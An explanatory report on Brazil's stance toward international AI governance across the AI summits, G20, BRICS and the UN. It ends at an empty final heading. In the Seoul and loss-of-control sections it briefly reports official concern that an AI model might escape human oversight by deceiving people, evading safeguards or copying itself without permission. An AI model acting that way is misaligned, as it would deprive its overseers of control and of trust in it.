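# Brazil's position on international AI governance at the AI summits, the UN and UNESCO

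## What Brazil asks for, and who speaks for it

Brazil wants states to write the international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations, where every country has a seat. It wants those rules to limit the technology's dangers and to help poorer countries develop and use it. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and his ministers have argued for this in the UN General Assembly, at UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) and in the G20 and BRICS groups of large economies. They have also done so at the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings held at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

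### The terms of the argument

Multilateral governance means rules that states negotiate and decide, usually in a body where each has a vote. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside states. The two overlap in practice, since UN negotiators may hear from companies and a mixed forum may include ministers. The dispute is over who makes the final decision. Brazil's vote counts as much as the United States' in the General Assembly, but influence depends more on money and technical knowledge in forums that include technology executives as well as ministers.

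A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brazil is mainly a customer, and this dependence explains its interest in digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control its own data, computing infrastructure and technology policy. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026), citing a 2025 study, puts Brazilian public spending on Google products at more than $200 million over three and a half years.

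Most of the texts that Brazil has negotiated on AI are non-binding declarations, which create no legal duty and which a government can endorse without asking its parliament. Other governments can still quote the agreed wording back to Brazil, and negotiators will probably start from it next time. Kirton and Warren (2024), in *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, counted 174 "politically binding" commitments in the declaration that G20 leaders issued in Rio de Janeiro that year. A leader who breaks such a commitment loses credibility but faces no other penalty.

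### Who makes the policy

The president sets Brazil's position and presents it at the General Assembly and at leaders' summits. The foreign ministry, known as Itamaraty, negotiates the texts and speaks when the president is absent. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, called for an inclusive process with proper representation of developing countries and warned of serious consequences for democracy if a few actors controlled AI unchecked, as O Mundo Diplomático reported. The science ministry manages technical cooperation. Its minister, Luciana Santos, oversaw Brazil's role in the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that supports research and pilot projects, and planned to have the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing act as Brazil's AI institute there from 2025.

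Other offices also speak for Brazil, depending on the subject. João Brant, the secretary for digital policy, spoke for Brazil's G20 presidency on the digital negotiations of 2024. Esther Dweck, the minister for public management, represented the country at the founding of a Chinese-led AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026.

Lula will continue to speak for Brazil in a new four-year term that begins on 5 January 2027. He won the runoff of 25 October 2026 with 51.79 per cent of the valid votes to Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's 48.21 per cent, with practically every vote counted, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Bolsonaro, who had led the first round, refused to concede and asked for an annulment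 after officials extended voting by two hours at the last minute. The president of the electoral court, Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Bolsonaro's father had appointed to the Supreme Court, replied that the longer hours had not changed the result, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026).

Lula's election victory makes it likely that Brazil will keep its current position. In his victory speech he called for stronger digital regulation and spoke of having defeated foreign interference carried out through digital platforms. He will have to work with a conservative Congress, which matters much more for treaties than for declarations.

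### The G20 texts of 2024

Brazil has twice chaired a major group that was writing about AI at the time. A chair can draft and propose text and broker agreement, but cannot impose its position, so the texts show what Brazil could get other members to accept. The first group was the G20, which includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, and works by consensus.

The digital economy ministers of the G20 (2024) met in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September. They put their paragraphs on AI under the heading of inclusive sustainable development and the reduction of inequality, which was Brazil's emphasis. The ministers worried that AI could widen gaps between and within countries, and called for capacity building, joint research and shared knowledge. They wanted all countries, especially developing ones, to be able to use data, computing power and open-source technology. They said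 technology transfer should be voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms". Brazil also presented a toolkit, produced with UNESCO's support, for assessing a country's readiness and capacity for AI.

Two months later in Rio, the G20 leaders devoted three paragraphs of their declaration to AI. They acknowledged that the discussion of international governance had to include developing countries, and they promised a "pro-innovation" approach that would limit risks while securing benefits. The wording is weak on the point Brazil cares about most, the role of the United Nations. The leaders recognised that role "alongside other existing fora", which gives the UN no precedence over the OECD, the G7 or the AI summits. They also reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles, which G20 governments had drawn from those of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. As chair, Brazil made modest gains on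 the institutional question and better ones on development.

### The BRICS statement of July 2025

Brazil next chaired BRICS, a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa that has since admitted other members. Neither the United States nor the European Union belongs. On 6 July 2025, again in Rio, the BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI. It is the fullest text on the subject that Brazil has steered as chair, and probably the nearest to its own preferences, though China, India and Russia also had to accept every line.

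**The role of the UN.** The BRICS leaders called for a collective effort "with the United Nations at its core", whereas the G20 had placed the UN alongside other forums. They argued that a proliferation of separate initiatives could deepen inequalities between countries and further erode multilateralism, and that fragmentation and duplication must be avoided "at all costs". They gave regional and multistakeholder frameworks a complementary role. The leaders also promised to help set up two UN bodies that member states had agreed to create: a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence for governments.

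**Development and access.** The leaders said that all countries, whatever their stage of development, have the right to benefit from AI and to develop it. They wanted cooperation to ease access to the technology and its "critical components", and to remove barriers to research finance. The phrase "critical components" is broad enough to cover advanced chips. They also wanted development banks to help close gaps in infrastructure. They set no funding amount or deadline for these aims.

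**Data and copyright.** The leaders said developing countries should have fair and secure access to good data, subject to laws on privacy, intellectual property and national security. Those exceptions give a reluctant government plenty of room to withhold data. The leaders were more definite on copyright, calling for protection against unauthorised use of works by AI, "fair remuneration mechanisms", and transparency about models' inputs and outputs. The G20 leaders had only mentioned respect for intellectual property, as one item in a longer list.

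**Open source.** *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), published by Brazil's public news agency, leads with the open-source clause. The BRICS leaders encouraged open-source development because it lets countries build their own capacity and lets outside researchers inspect and audit systems. They favoured specialised, resource-efficient open models, which a middle-income country can afford to build. The clause applies "in line with national policies and priorities", so any member may keep its models closed. It is also in slight tension with the copyright clause, since a developer who gives a model away has less income from which to pay authors.

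Brazil and its partners asked for a UN-centred negotiation but not a UN regulator. Nothing in the text would let the UN license a model, inspect a developer or overrule a national regulator. The leaders affirmed every country's right to set its own regulatory framework, and said global governance must operate under national frameworks and respect sovereignty. They also warned against regulatory fragmentation. To reconcile these aims, they called for compatible technical standards, written with the participation of public authorities and specialised UN agencies. These standards should not shut small firms and poorer countries out of the market.

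**Safety.** The leaders promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks", again in accordance with national policies and security considerations. The dangers they named include biased systems, fabricated images and text, lost jobs, environmental costs, fraud and computer attacks. They wanted "ultimate authority and oversight from humans". They also asked for a prudent approach to artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They said they feared that a few actors would own it and that others would come to depend on them.

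The leaders did not mention catastrophic risk in the statement, or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. The closest they came was human oversight. They proposed no tests before release, no capability threshold and no duty on frontier developers to report incidents, and they excluded military uses from the guidelines. The wording does not show whether Brazil wanted more and failed to get it. But Lula's own emphasis that day was the same as the statement's. He named concentrated power as the danger, telling the summit that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

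### The older multistakeholder tradition

A demand for rules made by states sounds odd from this particular country, because on the internet Brazil has long been a champion of the opposite method. Its Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, dates from a ministerial ordinance of May 1995 and brings together government, business, civil society and academics. A decree from Lula's first government, in 2003, gave outsiders the majority: twelve of the twenty-one members come from outside government, and their sectors elect them every three years, as explained in IRIS's *Government opens public consultation to change the governance model*. (The committee's English page lists "multilateralism" among its principles, a reminder that people do not always keep the two words apart.)

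Brazil promoted the model internationally in April 2014 through NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo on the future of internet governance. The meeting drew 1,480 participants from 97 countries and worked from 188 written contributions (NETmundial, 2014). Its non-binding statement called for the meaningful participation of governments, companies, civil society, technical experts, academics and users, and said their roles should be interpreted "in a flexible manner" depending on the issue.

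Ten years later, a second meeting in the same city extended the method to digital policy in general, including new technologies such as AI. Participants in NETmundial+10 (2024) adopted the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, thirteen principles followed by a sequence of steps: define the issue, identify who is affected, consult them, share information and draft. They also advised multilateral bodies to publish timetables showing when outsiders can contribute, record how they used each contribution and document dissent.

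CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) calls the choice between multilateral and multistakeholder governance a false dichotomy, and Brazil's official doctrine is compatible with that view. According to the Brazilian government's *Internet Governance*, non-governmental groups may lead on technical and operational matters, while governments remain responsible for the public policy consequences. Under this division, engineers and companies would help write AI standards, and states would decide on rights, markets and the distribution of benefits. The BRICS leaders and the São Paulo participants both complained that too many forums were working on the same problems.

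The fit is still imperfect. At São Paulo in 2024, the participants wanted relevant groups to join decision-making "on a genuinely equal footing". Fifteen months later, the BRICS leaders recalled "the fundamental and leading role of governments" and invited everyone else to contribute "within their respective roles and responsibilities". The BRICS wording lets companies and civil society take part, but not as equals. One argument for treating AI differently from the internet is that much of the internet's technical community worked in universities and non-profit bodies, whereas the expertise on frontier AI is mostly inside the firms that any rules would bind. Dias quotes the researcher Apar Gupta's criticism that the New Delhi summit gave multinational corporations "parity with sovereign governments" while civil society stayed outside. On that view, what the companies call multistakeholder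 governance has lost the features that made CGI.br worth copying.

### The smaller clubs

Brazil prefers the UN but also takes part in narrower groups. It is not a member of the OECD, but it adhered to the organisation's AI principles when they appeared in May 2019. These are non-binding standards on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability. Brazil joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and O Mundo Diplomático (2024) listed it among the members in August 2024, just after the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work. Santos said then that Brazil meant to take a more active part from 2025.

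The Chinese initiative is newer and has more legal weight. On 16 July 2026 Brazil was one of 29 countries to sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026), its planned work includes training programmes, the coordination of national strategies and scientific cooperation, including open-source projects. Five months earlier, in New Delhi, Lula had mentioned both this project and the Global Partnership and said that none of these forums could replace the universality of the UN, as ANBA, the Brazil-Arab news agency, reported.

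Signing anyway is hard to reconcile with a pledge to avoid duplication "at all costs". In defence of signing, the founders committed the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). A body that trains officials and shares software could also complement UN negotiations. But the agreement also promises work on global governance, which overlaps with the UN's work.

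Brazil has signed but is not yet a full member. The government said in July that joining would follow domestic procedures, including possible ratification. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first signatory to ratify, so Brazil had not ratified by then.

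## Brazil at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are looser than any of these groups because they have no permanent institution. Rafael Zanatta, co-director of the Brazilian digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, likened them to a "diplomatic fair" that the host government has wide freedom to arrange (*Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026*, 2025). Brazil has no vote at a summit, but it can ask the host to change the draft and then decide whether to sign. It signed the main texts from Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not those from Seoul.

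| Summit | Brazil's representative | Main text | Brazil's name on it? | Frontier risks | The UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Government delegation | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Only in the name of the UN's development goals |
| Seoul, May 2024 | None listed | Leaders' declaration and ministerial statement | No | Severe risks from weapons and from loss of human oversight | One of several forums for cooperation |
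| Paris, February 2025 | Mauro Vieira, foreign minister | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | Safety in general terms | Support for the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | President Lula | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Security in general terms | Absent |

### Bletchley Park

The British government held the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Brazil was one of 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union, according to the British government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Chile was the only other Latin American country to endorse it.

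In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments warned that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". People might misuse a model or fail to control one that does not do what its makers intended. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do, which made the risks hard to predict.

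The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and update it as models improved. They also agreed to write risk-based policies at home, which could include safety tests, ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, more openness from developers and more expertise inside government. They would support an international research network on frontier safety and meet again in 2024. Each country could fit its policies to its own laws and circumstances, so Brazil took on no obligation to test or restrict any model. The governments said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but set no deadline or penalty.

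The Bletchley Declaration gave Brazil little of what it usually asks for. It welcomes policies that would help developing countries build AI capacity but promises no money. It mentions the UN only in naming the UN Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030. On where governments should cooperate, it refers four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that applies equally to the UN and the G7. Brazil also accepted a warning about catastrophic harm that is missing from the BRICS statement it steered less than two years later.

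### Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil is not listed in either document. Brazil, China and Ireland are the only countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed in the ministerial statement.

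Neither text contains an explanation. The British government published the leaders' declaration in the name of the participants in the leaders' session, so Lula evidently did not take part. The ministerial list is less conclusive, because a government can send officials to a meeting without adding its name to the result.

Brazil's name is therefore missing from the most detailed account of frontier risk among the main summit texts. The ministers recognised that a model might give non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised that a model might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

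The Seoul texts also contain language that Brazil could have used. The ministers stressed "the importance of multilateral discussion" on safety and security, and encouraged developing countries to join the work. The leaders listed the UN first among the bodies they wanted to cooperate with, ahead of the G7, the G20 and the OECD. They also welcomed the talks on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN member states adopted that September. Brazil got roughly the same language from the G20 six months later, and less in New Delhi, where it did sign.

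### Paris

France, with India as co-chair, widened the summit agenda in February 2025. The participants' Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet is mostly about jobs, the environment, access to AI and avoiding market concentration. Vieira spoke for Brazil, which is on the official list of signatories, along with China and India.

Of the four summits, Paris produced the text closest to Brazil's position. The signatories praised the safety work done at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but they did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm or adopt any of the thresholds that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to prepare. They went further on the UN than the signatories at any other summit. They reaffirmed the promise in the Global Digital Compact to set up the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and said that governments should avoid duplicating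 each other's efforts.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, spoke of "hand-wringing about safety" at the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The two countries' refusal reduced the value of Brazil's success, since American companies build many of the frontier models and the American government had made no commitments.

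### Lula's speech in New Delhi

New Delhi was the first of the four summits to be held in a developing country and the only one at which Lula himself spoke. Correio Braziliense (2026) described the summit beforehand as the highlight of his seven-day trip to India and South Korea.

In his speech of 19 February 2026, Lula compared AI with aviation, nuclear technology, genetic engineering and the space race, all of which can spread well-being or damage it. He also argued that algorithms are "part of a complex power structure" and that AI will deepen historical inequalities without collective action, as IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026) reported. He saw computing capacity, infrastructure and capital as the things that matter.

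He applied the same argument to data, saying that a handful of conglomerates were appropriating what citizens, companies and public bodies produce, "without equivalent return in value generation and income in our territories". When a few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination", in Dias's translation.

Eight months before his own election, Lula also warned that AI-manipulated disinformation distorts elections and endangers democracy, according to *Mission to India* (2026), a page from Planalto, the presidential office. ANBA reports that he also named hate speech, child pornography and the killing of women as dangers, and LatestLY adds the exploitation of workers and autonomous weapons. He mentioned weapons even though the BRICS leaders had kept military uses out of their guidelines.

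Lula proposed "multilateral, inclusive, and development-oriented" international governance under the UN. UN Secretary-General Guterres made a similar case at the summit on the same day, saying that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires" (United Nations in India, 2026).

Lula also met Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that day. By Lula's account, they discussed Google's investments in Brazil, his government's plan to attract data centres, the risks of AI for women and girls, and the AI bill before Congress. Dias notes that the meeting ended with a promise to deepen the partnership. The meeting showed that Brazil still wants a lot from the companies Lula had just accused of domination, although a government can consistently criticise a supplier's power and negotiate with it.

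### The declaration that Brazil endorsed

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the UN or multilateralism. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries (including Brazil), the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press reports give lower figures because countries kept joining after the summit. There were 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

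The participants in New Delhi called for "multistakeholder engagement" in the preamble and a "multistakeholder approach" in the conclusion. They described their work as complementary to existing international initiatives, without naming any. They did not use the word "risk". They recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, whereas the Bletchley signatories had written about catastrophic harm.

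Most of the declaration is about spreading the use of AI. The participants wanted more affordable resources, including computing, as well as open-source applications "where appropriate", better access to research infrastructure, more training and more energy-efficient systems. Each theme has a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles. In most cases the participants "take note" of it, a diplomatic phrase that signals neither approval nor objection.

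Brazilian civil society had hoped for more from the summit. Beforehand, Zanatta thought a host from the Global South might offer an alternative to how rich countries talk about regulation, and might build on the BRICS statement. The Indian themes he quoted gave some grounds for this. They included helping all nations participate meaningfully in overseeing AI, and described the concentration of infrastructure in a few regions as a cause of inequality. The declaration includes neither idea.

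James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, made the harshest criticism in *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, published by CircleID. He wrote that the participants had left out technology transfer, economic regulation of the largest companies, and payment for data taken from developing countries. He also attacked the multistakeholder model. In his view, ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, began with inclusive language but ended up under corporate influence, with civil society in a decorative role. He expects worse with AI, because nobody can take part as an equal without billions of dollars' worth of computing power, data and talent.

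Görgen is right about the omissions, but he overstates the institutional damage when he writes that the declaration strips the UN of central responsibility for AI governance. A voluntary text cannot do that, and governments had never given the UN that responsibility at the earlier summits. His account of the internet is also hard to reconcile with Brazil's own experience of CGI.br. His point about the cost of frontier AI is stronger because it does not depend on what happened at ICANN.

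### Was Lula reluctant to sign?

According to Görgen, Lula disliked the absence of the UN and multilateralism and was reluctant to sign, and Brazil endorsed the text only at the last minute. Görgen names no source, but his professional title is one used in Brazil's federal civil service, so he may have heard this from colleagues. Dias repeats the story but credits it to Görgen, so it is not independent confirmation.

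The story is plausible, given what Lula said from the podium, but the public record neither confirms nor refutes it. In Planalto's *President Lula's press statement and press conference in New Delhi*, the official transcript for 22 February, Lula did not mention the declaration. He said that he had avoided controversial subjects in his bilateral meeting with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, because he had come "to discuss convergence between Brazil and India". Since he was describing only that meeting, his remark does not rule out an earlier objection to the declaration.

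On 10 February, nine days before the speech, officials in Brussels sent EU governments a revised draft of the declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It differs from the final version only in small corrections of language, and neither version mentions the UN. Brazil may have asked privately for a reference to the UN, before or after that date, but if so, the hosts did not add one.

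### The case for signing

The declaration required Brazil to concede very little. It is non-binding, the participants did not promise to keep AI out of the UN, and Lula argued for the UN in the same city on the declaration's date. Its emphasis on affordable access also overlaps with Brazil's demands, although its instruments are weak.

It also had unusually broad support. All the G7 countries and China endorsed it, making it the first main summit text since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support. Brookings suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting formal global governance. If India had drafted a text centred on the UN, the United States would probably have refused to sign it, as it did with the Paris statement. Brazil would then have had a text it liked better, but without the endorsement of the government whose companies it most wants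 to restrain.

Brazil also had its relationship with the host to consider. India took over the chair of BRICS in 2026, and Lula was about to sign a series of agreements with Modi. Brazil could still have stayed out, as South Africa did, alone among the five original BRICS countries.

The stronger criticism is that Brazil signed without a visible objection, as the official list has no reservation beside its name. A short statement regretting the omission of the UN would have let Brazil join the consensus and still protect its position. Without one, other governments can cite Brazil's endorsement when they argue for multistakeholder arrangements at the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027.

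### The digital partnership with India

Lula's trip also produced a more practical result, the Brazil-India Digital Partnership for the Future. The two governments agreed to cooperate on AI development and on digital public infrastructure, which includes shared systems for identity and payments. Dias reports that the cooperation includes exchanges on national strategies and on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Zanatta told her that Brazil was looking for countries with large populations, some capacity to invest in science, and an awareness of their possible place in the AI supply chain.

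India fits that description, but it is also moving closer to the United States. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI and semiconductor supply chain security. Brazil is not a member. Zanatta said that Modi had spent the previous year pursuing an industrial policy for minerals, chips, data centres and training that was "very much aligned" with American wishes.

Görgen assessed the consequences for Brazil in CircleID. Members of Pax Silica get help from American diplomats in buying advanced chips, while countries outside it may fall further behind with each new generation of hardware. He concedes that membership would oblige Brazil to align its export and security policies with Washington's, so staying out is not necessarily a disadvantage in the short term. The partnership with India can help Brazil build public services and exchange knowledge about language models,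 but it does not solve the problem of getting advanced chips.

### The technical work around the summits

Brazil has a small part in the scientific work that the summits started. After Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each participating government nominates a member of the report's expert advisory panel, which comments on drafts written by independent specialists. Brazil's nominee for the first full report, published in January 2025, was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo.

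Bengio presented the next edition in New Delhi. According to Brookings, it covers dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. The panel therefore gives Brazil access to a much more specific discussion of frontier risk than any of the declarations the country has signed since 2023.

Brazil was not among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The network grew out of a statement on safety science that leaders at the Seoul summit attached to their declaration. It began work in November 2024 with the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, so a country did not need to be rich or have a frontier developer to join.

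Brazil could also form an institute from its existing universities and national laboratories, without creating a large new agency. China's equivalent is a consortium of existing research organisations, as Zanatta explains, and India's connects a central hub to outside centres. The ministers in Seoul wanted the institutes to share test data, write common guidelines for safety testing and take account of different languages and cultures. Because Brazil is outside the network, it has less influence over whether those tests work in Portuguese.

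## Brazil at the United Nations

Brazil's president traditionally speaks first in the UN General Assembly's general debate each September, and Lula has used the speech to present his position on AI to all 193 member states. Since 2024, the Assembly has set up two AI bodies that give Brazil part of what it wanted.

### The General Assembly speeches

In his September 2023 address, *Speech by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva* (2023), Lula talked about disinformation, cybercrime and apps that undermine labour law, which are problems of digital platforms in general. He did not yet treat AI as a separate issue.

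At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, President Lula proposed a global and representative system of AI governance whose benefits would be "shared by all", as Verdélio (2024) reported for Brazil's public news agency. He said that existing institutions did not work in the current geopolitical situation and perpetuated privileges.

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. *President Lula's speech at the Summit of the Future opening* (2024) welcomed the Compact as a starting point for inclusive digital governance, but said the package as a whole lacked ambition. Two days later, Lula told the General Assembly that the difficulty of approving the Pact showed "the weakening of our collective capacity for negotiation and dialogue".

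That second address, *Speech by President Lula* (Lula da Silva, 2024), contains his fullest Assembly passage on AI up to 2025. He described "a true oligopoly of knowledge", with control passing to a few people and companies in even fewer countries. He wanted AI to reflect the Global South, strengthen cultural diversity, respect human rights, protect personal data and, above all, be a tool for peace. He asked for "intergovernmental governance of Artificial Intelligence, in which all States have a seat". In calling for "intergovernmental" governance, he went further than the Compact, in which governments had promised companies, researchers and civil society a place in the new discussions.

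Lula devoted one sentence of his September 2025 UN speech to AI. He said Brazil was committed to "building multilateral governance" to reduce AI's risks, in line with the Compact, according to the transcript in Rev's *Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva Speaks at U.N.* He had stopped asking for something new and was supporting what governments had already agreed. For the climate, he proposed a council linked to the General Assembly with the power to monitor countries' commitments, but he suggested nothing comparable for AI.

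Most of what Lula said about technology that day concerned Brazil's own laws. He defended the regulation of online platforms, praised a new law protecting children on the internet and mentioned bills on digital competition and data centres. In *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil's Efforts to Regulate Tech*, Martins (2025) sets the speech against growing American pressure on Brazil over its platform regulation. She approves of his defence of regulation but thinks he made a mistake on data centres.

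Lula's tone was harsher on 22 September 2026 than in 2024, when he had objected to the concentration of knowledge. This time he said that the world was living through an unprecedented technological revolution "with great risks and opportunities", and that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be an unforgivable historical omission, according to *'Brasil não cabe no quintal de ninguém', declara Lula em discurso* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. He also accused "techno-oligarchs" of wanting neoliberalism without rules, according to the headline of Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026).

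Brazil's presidential election probably explains some of that harshness. Lula spoke twelve days before the first round, and Terra's *Veja como foi o discurso de Lula na Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2026) noted the speech's campaign tone.

President Donald Trump spoke next and, according to Terra, said that AI should be called "superintelligence". Lula, by contrast, had treated AI as a business that governments had failed to regulate. *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026) lists AI regulation among the subjects on which the two presidents took different positions.

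### The warning about losing control

Three months before that speech, Lula had spoken of AI in much more alarming terms, calling it a monster that will escape human control, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026), published on 25 June. The newspaper also reports that Brazil leads Latin America in adopting AI and ranks second or third in the world in its use of ChatGPT, depending on the measure.

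Other statements from that month were closer to Brazil's usual position. Lula called for multilateral governance and said that countries must be able to choose their own path of technological development, according to Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Brasil 247's *Celso Amorim defende regulação das big techs* (2026) reported that Celso Amorim, his foreign policy adviser, warned of AI's risks to democracy and argued that states cannot give up their capacity to regulate when faced with the platforms' power.

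The fear of losing control of AI is a minor part of Brazil's formal positions. Brazil accepted a version of it by endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, and under Brazil's chairmanship the BRICS leaders asked for human oversight. But Lula did not raise it in his 2024 or 2025 Assembly speeches, and he did not specify the "great risks" in the 2026 passage quoted by Sputnik Brasil. He has also not turned the warning into a diplomatic proposal, such as mandatory tests or a limit on dangerous capabilities. The warning is therefore better evidence of Lula's concerns than of Brazil's negotiating aims.

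### How the UN got its two AI bodies

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General Guterres appointed in October 2023 with about 40 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. One was Estela Aranha, who was then responsible for digital rights at Brazil's justice ministry. The members served in a personal capacity, so their recommendations do not count as Brazilian policy.

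In their final report in September 2024, the experts proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries, an exchange on technical standards and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. They did not recommend an international regulator at that stage.

Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact later that month. They asked the secretary-general to develop options for voluntary financing but did not create a fund. The Compact is non-binding and does not cover military AI.

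Settling how the two bodies would work took another eleven months. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote in August 2025. Baerbock opened the meeting that launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September, two days after Lula's speech (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general invites applications and proposes a list, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, which prevents the United States and China from filling the Panel with their own experts. Members must also disclose conflicts of interest.

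The Panel's main job is to write an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can warn governments of a growing danger but cannot tell them which law to pass. The Panel has no power to inspect companies or demand access to unreleased models.

All member states can take part in the Global Dialogue, as can companies, researchers and civil society. Governments share experience on subjects such as safety, human rights, capacity building and the compatibility of national rules. The Panel presents its findings there, and the two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, summarise the discussion. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules or settle disputes between states. Its first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good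 summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The second is due in New York in 2027.

Lula asked in 2024 for every state to have a seat, and every state now has one, but states have no decisions to make there. The arrangement is also less intergovernmental than his wording suggested, and the UN described even the launch as a "multi-stakeholder" meeting.

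### Brazil's votes and its member of the Panel

The General Assembly usually adopts resolutions on civilian AI without a vote, so Brazil's voting record is a poor guide to its position. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI this way, and in July 2024 a Chinese-led resolution on capacity building. Brazil, the United States and China joined the consensus both times.

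In February 2026, the Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Brazil did neither. The American representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but most US allies voted for the appointments.

The Panel's members include Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco. She does not represent Brazil's government, but she knows the country's research and conditions and will help decide which evidence the Panel presents to governments.

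### Autonomous weapons

Brazil goes further on weapons than on civilian AI. It wants a treaty with binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and it wants people to keep meaningful control over the use of force. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Soares Damico, chaired them in 2022 and 2023. They work by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. Brazil also supports discussion in the General Assembly, where it voted for resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024. The second passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, but it committed states only to more consultations.

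### The case for the UN

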